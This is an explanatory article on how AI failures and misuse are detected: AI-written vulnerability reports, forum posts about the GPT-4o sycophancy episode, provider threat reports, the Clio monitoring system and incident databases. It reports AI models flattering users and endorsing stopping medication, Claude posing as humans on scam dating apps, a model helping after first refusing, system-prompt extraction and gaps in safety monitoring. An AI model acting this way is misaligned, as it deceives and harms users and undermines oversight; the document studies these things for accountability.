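In January 2026, someone sent the maintainers of Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, a ten-point security analysis generated with Claude. One attack scenario, labelled "Validated", depended on an outsider being able to change a web address that was in fact a constant written into the code. Two months later, a reporter with no expertise in the relevant processor sent a much more modest report, which was correct, to the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The reporter told them that one safety check had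 its logic backwards and mentioned that Claude had found the error.

Good writing used to be useful evidence that a reporter had done careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have weakened this evidence, though it still has some value. Across all the reports with a verdict in Liu and colleagues' study, highly complete ones were more likely to be valid than moderately complete ones.

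The chance that a report was valid also varied with what people used AI for. Liu and colleagues measure this with *odds ratios*, which compare the odds that a report is valid with and without a given use of AI, after allowing for other differences. For help with reproducing and testing the fault, the ratio was 2.25, so a report that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being valid would have a 69% chance. For help with diagnosis, it was 1.42, or 59% in the same example. For help with writing, it was 1.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. The estimate for reproduction is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 4.38), and people who reproduce a fault may simply be more careful.

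AI-written reproducers were also less dependable. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of them, compared with 5.14% of the rest. Only 34 reproducers in the sample were AI-written, so the first figure represents eight rejections, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the benefit of using AI for reproduction, because a reproducer helps only once somebody has run it and seen the fault.

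Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of bugs they had found by using AI with *fuzzing*. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbered sets of generated inputs until something breaks. They reran each reproducer (the code or input that triggers the bug) on the latest version, had colleagues check for mistakes, and made a named person responsible for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 reports (69.81%), rejected two and had not clearly decided on the other 14. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the 25.51% of AI-discovered reports in their dataset that were confirmed.

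That comparison favors their method, because fuzzing tends to produce crashes, which are easy to verify. Among reports with a verdict, maintainers confirmed 73% of all fuzzing bugs in the dataset and 95% of Liu and colleagues' own. This is still a good result, but it comes from a small group of experts, and there was no control group.

### Reports about AI behaviour

Reports about AI systems will probably also be easier to write than to check. A model can describe a chatbot's invented returns policy as fluently as a memory error in curl, and may exaggerate either. Curl's maintainers also receive reports about strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Someone who uses a model to search for chatbot failures could similarly produce hundreds of prompts that no customer would type.

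A reproducer may be less useful for checking reports about chatbots than for checking software bug reports. If a maintainer runs a made-up reproducer for curl and nothing happens, that is usually enough to close the report. A few clean runs can't rule out an occasional chatbot error, so refuting a false report takes far longer than the three hours assumed for curl. A model can also invent the transcript. With a session ID, the provider can easily check the transcript against its logs, but an editor at an incident database can't.

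### Which defences work?

Ending payment removes the financial incentive to submit unchecked reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, has suspended its rewards too, and accepts AI-assisted reports only if the reporter has verified them by hand and can supply screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Curl has received more reports of real vulnerabilities without a bounty than it did with one. But finding a vulnerability in curl brings some prestige, and finding a flaw in a shop's chatbot probably wouldn't, so a smaller programme that stopped paying might lose its best reporters.

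Google tried a different approach for Android and Chrome. In May it raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and shifted its criteria towards quality and real-world impact, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). That could attract better researchers, but a bigger reward also gives people more reason to submit doubtful reports in the hope that one pays.

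Requiring a working reproducer has the best support because it moves some of the checking back to the person who benefits from the report. Baltes and colleagues would require one for every bug report, because nobody can verify whether a reporter has disclosed all AI use. Google's stricter rules in March didn't prevent the October pause, although they covered only part of its programme. For AI behaviour, a reasonable equivalent is the exact prompts, the session ID, and the number of attempts and failures. A bounty hunter can supply these, but a customer who saw one wrong answer usually can't. Customer complaints therefore need a separate route with a lower standard of proof.

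A reporter's reputation is less useful when many reporters are new. Liu and colleagues found 1,939 AI-involved reports from 1,385 accounts in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 1.4 each, so maintainers had little record of such reports by which to judge most of these people. Baltes and colleagues suggest returning incomplete submissions first and restricting only people who repeatedly break the rules. Unlike curl's instant bans in 2025, this gives an honest beginner another chance.

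Maintainers are also using AI. It contributed to 3.4% of their replies in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024, mostly through automated bots. Baltes and colleagues recommend it for jobs whose results a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicates. Duplicates are a growing problem because different people run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its security list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason. Letting AI reject reports by itself is riskier, because it may miss the same things as the model that wrote them, and someone whose report of a real flaw is rejected may not try again. Baltes and colleagues would allow this only after a project has measured the tool's error rate and found it acceptable.

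Better filtering doesn't help with reports that are true. HackerOne said it paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws found in open-source software, because AI-assisted research was finding them faster than projects could fix them. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in its public tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read the tracker, and may have several weeks to exploit a flaw before a fixed version comes out. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws but keeps serious ones private.

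## What do users reveal on public question forums?

A customer who can't supply the evidence a bug tracker requires can still describe a chatbot's wrong answer on a public forum in a few minutes. Other people will probably read the post before anyone has checked it. Some failures therefore appear on forums very early and in users' own words, along with jokes, misunderstandings and staged examples.

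### Three kinds of forum

Programmers go to Stack Overflow because they are stuck. Each thread has one question with competing answers, which readers vote up or down. The OECD uses AI-related questions there as data on how the subject develops, according to its methodological note *Stack Overflow*.

The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Suppose a programmer at Dana's furniture shop asks why the chatbot ignores the returns page, and accepts an answer that suggests pasting the page into every prompt because it works. The mark shows that the symptom went away for one person, but the supplier's software may still fail to find the page in other shops. Votes are weaker evidence, because some voters have tried the answer and others just find it plausible. A later comment that the fix no longer works in a new version can be more informative than either.

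Reddit is made up of discussion boards, called *subreddits*, where votes help decide which posts people see. People post to complain, to warn others, to get a laugh or to find out whether anybody else has had the same experience. They usually start a thread with a story or a screenshot. Readers may upvote a post because they believe it or only because they find it funny. A "same here" reply suggests that the problem isn't one person's mistake, especially if it includes a prompt and an output. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people whose chatbot works normally have no reason to reply.

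Companies such as OpenAI also run community boards for their own products. People post there partly hoping that staff will see their posts and check the logs. But a reply promising to look into a problem only acknowledges the complaint, and the diagnosis may then move out of public view, as in the GPT 5.5 thread. The company also moderates the board, so it decides which complaints stay up.

### The flattering chatbot

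On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and recommended investing $30,000. VentureBeat (2025) reported on an X post by Josh Whiton, who had asked ChatGPT about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English and received an estimate of 130 to 145. More worryingly, Reddit users discussed replies that congratulated people for stopping their medication, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). One user wrote that a friend with relationship problems used to get good advice from ChatGPT,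 but that it now endorsed every negative thought and recommended breaking up.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company thanked the people who had spoken up.

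A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an *A/B test*, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The company sided with the positive results and later called this "the wrong call". It had no such test even though, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), its own specification for its models has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

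OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each good when viewed separately, had combined to cause the problem. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the fault that users' posts helped to expose. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a single reply, and flattery is pleasant to receive. People who post have often compared several replies, or seen what the chatbot told a friend, and have begun to wonder about it.

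The posts described the symptom well but were a poor guide to its cause. One popular Reddit post accused OpenAI of manipulating its users psychologically. OpenAI blamed a mistake in training and a bad decision to launch, though a company would be unlikely to call its own conduct manipulation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two, which was a sensible way to look for the cause. An OpenAI employee said the original system prompt had contributed, but even a genuine copy couldn't have shown the change in how OpenAI trained the model.

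### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, call this kind of investigation an *everyday algorithm audit*, in which ordinary users detect, question and try to understand a harmful behaviour they came across while using a system. An audit can have four phases: somebody notices the problem, others become aware of it, people form and test hypotheses, and ideally the company fixes it. Many audits stop before the last phase.

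Their main example began when a researcher, Colin Madland, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped it to show only Madland. Other users posted their own pictures, building on each other's results and finding evidence for and against a racial pattern. A few Twitter employees took part too, but the users' tests contradicted their suggestions. Twitter had said it tested the cropping system for bias before using it.

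Users can find problems that a testing team misses because they bring situations and knowledge the team lacks. One company's team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After the launch, it learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A Persian speaker noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the sentence was addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who doesn't read Persian would have been unlikely to spot this.

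How well users can test a suspicion depends partly on how easily the platform lets them talk to each other. Small business owners used Yelp's forums to discuss whether its review filter penalised companies that didn't advertise there. Booking.com's users had few ways to talk to each other, so they mostly investigated its hotel ratings alone. A researcher who had noticed the same ratings problem while using the site as a customer later ran a formal audit to get firmer evidence.

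These cases show what users can achieve, but not how often they succeed. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases by starting with high-profile ones they already knew and searching news and social media for more. This search would have missed any user complaint that got no replies and no press coverage.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to relying on social media. The sycophancy problem was ideal for social media because it affected almost everyone and anyone could produce a funny or shocking screenshot. A problem that affects few people, or takes three paragraphs to explain, may never spread. Dana's wrong returns period is typical, because it matters only to the customers of one furniture shop and looks like an ordinary answer in a screenshot.

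Even alarming posts don't always get a response. At about the same time, Reddit users described relatives and partners who had developed severe delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. The stories reached national magazines, but Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no company post that explicitly addressed them. They suggest that likes and reposts on X roughly showed how many people had noticed the sycophancy, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features emphasise individual stories, which are easier to treat as exceptions. They acknowledge that this is speculation. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI could fix most of the sycophancy by restoring the previous model, but had no such remedy for delusions that had developed before the update.

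### What gets posted on Reddit

Researchers can look for less spectacular problems by collecting posts in bulk. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered discussions of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from 51 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2025. Seven of the subreddits were about particular chatbots, 24 covered AI more broadly and 20 were popular general boards. After removing duplicates, irrelevant posts and very short comments, they kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They then used a language model to sort the problems people described into seven categories from NIST's risk management framework. The model's labels matched the researchers' own coding for 87% of a sample of 200 entries.

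Reliability, which includes false statements and inconsistent performance, was the largest category for every chatbot and averaged 61% of the reports. Accountability and transparency followed with 16%, then security and resilience with 10%. Safety complaints were more common for ChatGPT than chance would predict, as were privacy complaints for Gemini and security and resilience complaints for Claude. Many of the security and resilience complaints about Claude described an unstable service rather than hacking.

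Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report what is obvious in daily use. Users can see that an answer is wrong or that the service is down, but they may never learn that a chatbot treats other people differently. The study's software fetched each board's top-ranking posts, so voters had already chosen much of the material, which probably strengthened the bias toward obvious problems. The 61% is therefore a share of what people discussed in popular threads, and the share among all complaints could be higher or lower.

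The filtering also removed useful evidence. Li and colleagues dropped comments of ten words or fewer, such as "agree", because they wanted descriptions of people's experiences. But a hundred short replies of "same here" are often the only sign on Reddit that a problem is widespread. The figures for the smallest categories are also unreliable. Explainability made up 1.2% of the reports, and the language model misclassified about 13%. If one in ten of those errors were labeled explainability, they could account for the whole category.

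*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a single subreddit, dated December 2022 to November 2025. It included posts of any rank, which avoided the bias towards top-ranking posts. It used software to find recurring themes in the text rather than starting with fixed categories, and then measured how often each theme appeared over time.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Each topic still made up only about 2% of the board's posts (2,253 on therapy and 2,926 on companionship). Dai, Garcia and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the increase, since OpenAI launched other features around the same time.

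They then tested whether somebody could have noticed the trend as it happened. Their monitoring method learns the themes in an initial batch of posts and lets a person choose which ones to watch. As new posts arrive, it tests whether a theme has become more common by more than a set margin. Running an ordinary significance test every day would eventually produce a false alarm, so the method uses *anytime-valid* tests, which keep the chance of ever raising one below a fixed limit.

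The method, when run on the old posts, detected the rise in emotional use as early as October 2024, six months before the sycophancy update. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much even a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. Posts on the subject had been rising throughout the intervening year on the largest public forum about ChatGPT.

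This is a promising result, but Dai, Garcia and colleagues designed the test after they knew what had happened. In 2024, someone would have had to choose this theme to watch from among dozens. The alert would also have shown only a change in what people posted about, not that anyone had been harmed. In fact, 20% of the posts about therapy alone described a positive effect on the user's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

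The number of posts on a subject is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. People post about what seems new or upsetting, so posts about programming with ChatGPT became rarer as that use became routine. Strong feelings make people post more. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about it (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment. In OpenAI's own data, such uses made up about 2% of messages. Dai, Garcia and colleagues plausibly see this gap as evidence of how much the change mattered to those users. Estimating such use from the complaints would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 15.

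### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, the forum best suited to careful technical answers, has nearly stopped receiving questions. The table shows its new questions per month, from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
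| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September figure is 99.5% below the peak. October had 808 questions by the 24th, so it probably ended at about 1,000. The exact counts are uncertain because they depend on when someone runs the query. In August, PPC Land (2026) reported 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July. In October, KIberblick reported 1,705 and 1,175 for the same months. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain why July's count fell but not why June's rose. Both sets of counts are still far below the peak.

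Questions had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots are not the only cause of the decline. Many programmers blame the frequent closing of questions and the site's harsh tone towards beginners. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. But the steepest fall came after ChatGPT's launch, because a chatbot answers in seconds and never closes a question as a duplicate.

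Stack Overflow's reply, reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), is that people now use the site differently. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, while developers reported asking harder ones and checking AI-generated answers there. Some independent evidence supports this. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. If that pattern had continued, the site would have lost mostly repeats and kept the unusual failures, and the decline would matter much less to anyone studying AI faults. But the rise was only about 1,700 questions a month, and by September 2026 the whole site received fewer than that, so most of the hard questions must have gone too.

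It is less clear who is leaving. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI gives the best answers, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the most committed members mostly stayed. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation members were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The studies cover different communities and measure different things, so both could be right. Losing newcomers reduces the number of reports, and losing experts leaves fewer people who can tell a real fault from a mistake in the user's code.

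People still ask these questions, but a programmer whose AI coding tool produces a strange error now often asks the tool instead of a public forum. The provider may have that conversation in its logs, but researchers and other people with the same error can't find it. A public thread would also have had a date and comments from people who disagreed.

Reddit is much more active than Stack Overflow. After filtering, r/ChatGPT averaged 125 posts a day over the three years that Dai, Garcia and colleagues studied, so eight typical days brought more posts than Stack Overflow received in all of September 2026. The move from Stack Overflow to Reddit changes what people record. Reddit gets many more stories about how a chatbot behaved, but its threads have no accepted answer and the discussion usually moves on within days.

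### What a thread leaves out

Many posts don't identify the system that failed. In April 2025, someone who wrote that "ChatGPT" had misbehaved could have been using any of seven models. Even users who knew they had GPT-4o couldn't easily tell which version, because OpenAI hadn't announced the update and later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, so some of the complaints may have been about an earlier update. The problem is worse in large collections. Li and colleagues sorted reports by chatbot but not by version, so their results for ChatGPT combine very different models from a period of two and a half years.

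Personal settings cause further confusion. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Two people could therefore enter the same prompt on the same day and get different answers, so a reply of "works fine for me" wouldn't show that the original poster was wrong.

Users also delete posts, and moderators remove them. Dai, Garcia and colleagues excluded these posts, which is considerate towards the people who wrote them. But their data would then miss someone who described a breakdown and later deleted the post, or a post removed because it broke the board's rules by quoting harmful output. Shen and colleagues left out some details of a complaint that Twitter's software had cropped out two women's heads, because the user who first raised it had since deleted their account. Li and colleagues paraphrased quotations to protect people's privacy,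 so readers can't look up the original threads.

A growing share of forum text may come from AI. Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike over the company's policy on AI-generated content, in a dispute that ended in August 2023. One theme in the r/ChatGPT study consisted largely of long, poetic passages that appear to be AI-generated. These passages do limited damage, because a user who pastes in a chatbot's strange monologue is showing other people what it produced. AI-written accounts of supposed personal experiences are a bigger problem. A forum has no session ID or reproducer to check them against, and a few invented "same here" replies would make a false story look confirmed.

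People also provoke failures so they can post them. One of the most disturbing replies in the sycophancy case praised somebody for stopping their medication and leaving their family, who they believed were sending radio signals through the walls. VentureBeat's report shows that an account called AISafetyMemes had written the prompt as an example. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. Dai, Raji and colleagues compare such posts to informal *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

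A provoked failure can still reveal a serious flaw. Somebody with an eating disorder might type the same words, and ChatGPT could not detect that this user was pretending. But nobody was harmed in that conversation, so it isn't an incident, and it doesn't show how often vulnerable people received such replies. Later summaries can obscure the difference between a provoked failure and an incident. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the radio-signals exchange among the cases users reported, without mentioning that the prompt was an example.

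Users can easily stage a failure in screenshots by leaving out earlier messages in which they told the chatbot to play a role. One user posted several screenshots that ended in what the user called an endorsement of terrorism, and Georgetown Law sensibly writes that ChatGPT "allegedly" supported such plans. A post is much more useful if the user includes the full prompt and says that the conversation was new, because others can then try it. An occasional fault may still not reappear.

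## How does misuse come to light?

Misuse rarely reaches a bug tracker or a forum. A customer who catches a chatbot inventing a returns policy has a reason to post about it, but a fraudster who uses one to write a convincing love letter has got what they wanted and keeps quiet. There may also be no fault to report, and the victim sees only the letter, which a human could have written.

Unlike an engineer with a bug report, an investigator also has to establish who was using the system and what they planned to do with the output, and the output may show neither. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised themselves as fully human, although Anthropic's model Claude played about three of every four people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude used more than 4,700 invented profiles to talk to at least 25,000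 people, who had to buy coins once they used up their message allowance. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charging could be seen in any of the conversations.

### Who sees what

Several groups can notice misuse, but each sees a different part of it.

| Who | What they observe | What they usually infer | What outsiders can check |
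|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, outputs and account details | Identity, intent and what happened afterwards | Any websites or posts the provider names |
| Targeted platform, such as a messaging app | Fake profiles, suspicious behaviour, users' complaints | Whether AI produced the content | Public posts, while they stay up |
| Victims and police | Messages, payments, sometimes seized devices | Which tool the offender used | Public alerts and court records |
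| Child-protection hotline | The image and where it appeared | Whether AI made it, and whether it shows a real child | Mostly totals |
| Security firm | Malicious code and traces on a victim's network | Whether AI helped to write the code | Technical details that other firms can compare |
| Journalist | Victims' accounts, documents, tests of a tool | How widespread the abuse is | Named sources and published documents |

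An investigation often starts with one group and needs evidence from another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. In ChatGPT, OpenAI found fake dating profiles, forged passports and messages promising risk-free investments. It concluded that the scammers were probably working in or near Poipet. Their conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. Some conversations also referred to detention and escape attempts, so some of the scammers may have been trafficking victims themselves. Any who were would have had good reason to report the operation but little chance to do so safely.

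Victims can usually prove a payment more easily than the use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that posed as lawyers and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm are good independent evidence that the scam existed, but the evidence that it involved ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. The scammers mostly used the chatbot to translate messages, and a victim can't tell from a fluent letter who or what translated it. One website connected to the scam imitated the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, and clicking "file a complaint" there led to a Telegram account run by an impostor.

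Hotlines can find abuse that no victim has reported. At the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, trained analysts can lawfully examine images of child sexual abuse. They may recognise an AI-generated image from visual errors or from what the uploader wrote about it, but the errors become rarer as the tools improve. Other researchers can't easily repeat the analysis, because possessing the images is a crime in many countries.

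Security firms face a similar problem with code. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attacker with a *zero-day exploit* (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that "we believe was developed with AI". Google's caution is sensible, because finished code carries no reliable record of who or what wrote it. Google is better placed than most to find out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Google's own Gemini models with break-in investigations at other organisations by Mandiant, its security business. Google may therefore see an attacker's prompts as well as the damage, but only if the attacker used Gemini.

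Journalists can talk to victims whom providers never meet. They can also test an abusive app themselves, which shows what it can do but not how many people have used it to cause harm.

### What threat reports show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish *threat reports*, which describe misuse the companies have found and stopped. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine months of cases, including spying, fraud, weapons development and attempts by rival companies to copy its models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify the people behind it, ban their accounts and share their findings with others who can act on them.

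In a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, OpenAI found users who described themselves as scam workers, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. It published a redacted letter demanding money, and part of a status report that listed each victim and how much the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. But OpenAI describes the harm inconsistently. It first says the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", then explains that its main evidence is what the scammers typed, which suggests they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time. Some of those targets may not have lost money, and a scam worker writing a status report may exaggerate to please the boss.

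Anthropic had to make a similar inference about a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic reasonably concludes that the test appears to have failed, but it saw only the conversation, not the test.

Readers can check some claims about misuse themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Anyone with a search engine can repeat that test, but the link between the ChatGPT accounts and Russia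 is harder to check because it depends largely on records that OpenAI holds.

Other companies sometimes publish evidence that supports a developer's account of misuse. Anthropic attributes one espionage campaign to a Russian group that, among other things, tampered with hotel wifi to reach its targets. Microsoft had published an analysis of that technique in July. That analysis makes the attack easier to believe, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

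The published cases are a poor sample of misuse. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so attackers who left few traces are probably missing. An account's owner may also be innocent. In one case, an attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from another organisation, so the activity would at first have appeared to come from the victim.

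### Vigilance and secrecy

Publishing investigations makes a company look watchful, and the company chooses which ones to publish. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported OpenAI's statement, based on internal signals, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. This may be true, but OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises. It can easily count people who paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is a scam, but it is harder to count scammers who ask for help translating a friendly message.

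Some reports also involve the company's commercial interests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a covert Chinese campaign against new US data centres, which OpenAI needs for its products. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, a competitor, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude and train its own models on them. These interests make evidence from outside the company more valuable, though they don't make the findings false.

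The admissions in these reports are more persuasive because they make the company look worse. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude refused to write a surveillance report for a user linked to Chinese security services, then helped when the user tried again. Its guidance named ten private citizens to target. In another case, the operator of a platform that Anthropic had banned was back within days. But these cases also partly serve Anthropic's interests, because they support its argument that providers need to retain some data and check who their users are.

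Providers have good reasons to withhold detail. A full account of how a provider detected an offender would help the next one avoid detection, and victims don't want strangers reading their messages. In its five biology cases, Anthropic named some of the viruses, such as chikungunya, but left out the countries, the institutions and details of the exact agents and techniques. The people in these cases are working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. The same research could help to develop a vaccine or make a disease more dangerous, and an outside biologist can't judge which was more likely without these details.

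Providers can give sensitive evidence to people who can act on it. For the dating apps, Anthropic published some web domains and app names but sent the identities behind the app-store listings directly to Apple and Google. Sharing evidence privately helps stop the operation, but it doesn't let the public check Anthropic's account. An independent reviewer examining a sample of cases in confidence would be a better check than publishing everything.

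### Looking for patterns in private conversations

Providers can't have staff read millions of conversations a day, and many users would object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns without staff reading the conversations. One language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups summaries with similar meanings, and another model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst can then see, for example, that many people want help with job applications, without seeing anyone's CV.

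For safety investigations, Anthropic drops some of these protections. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. In one investigation, the system grouped conversations from many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Investigators looked at the accounts together, found that they were part of a coordinated operation and removed them.

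In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, the system placed 94% in the right broad category, but recognising a topic is easier than recognising misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also compared Anthropic's safety filters with a language model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The filters had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The ratings weren't perfect either, so these comparisons are better for finding weak spots than for measuring how much misuse the filters miss.

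Because the system looks for patterns, it may miss a single extreme case. It also has no record of what users do after they close the chat, and it can't reliably distinguish a blackmail letter written for a novel from a real one. It excludes some customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. In one of the biology cases, a reseller used a service covered by such a contract to hide its customers' requests.

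The summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system with invented medical conversations and recovered a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic has since given some outside researchers access to the system, and said that independent auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't adequately rule out their kind of attack.

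The largest gap in detection is AI that runs on users' own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system kept running because it uses models on the agency's own computers. In a similar case, ChatGPT refused to help a user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI might never have known that the campaign went ahead.

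### What reaches the incident databases

Cases that no provider can see may still be reported in the press and then added to an incident database. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of them practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and then settled their disagreements. An incident could have several causes, which the paper calls failure modes. The most common was *malicious use*, found in 198 incidents (40%), while hallucination was found in 56. Most of the harm fell on people or organisations that hadn't used the AI system.

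The causes of incidents differed greatly by type of output. Malicious use was the leading cause of incidents involving images, audio or video, while hallucination was prominent in those involving text. The scammers in OpenAI's reports used text constantly, but journalists are less likely to see an AI story in a well-translated email than in a fake video of a politician.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's automated monitor. It assigned 297 (22%) to misuse, including 228 (17%) to malicious use. These shares can't be compared directly with the 40% in the earlier study, because this one included older kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, and allowed only one main cause per incident.

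Under that rule, a count of malicious use alone would miss more than three quarters of the incidents in which the harm to the child was sexualisation or sexual exploitation. There were 447 of these, and malicious use was the main cause in only 100. Jiao and colleagues put 138 under "contextual norms violation", which means using a system in a way that breaks expectations about safety or age, and 78 under failure to follow rules or regulations. The coders also disagreed about some causes. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They found it especially hard to separate malicious use from improper use, and treat their findings about causes as provisional.

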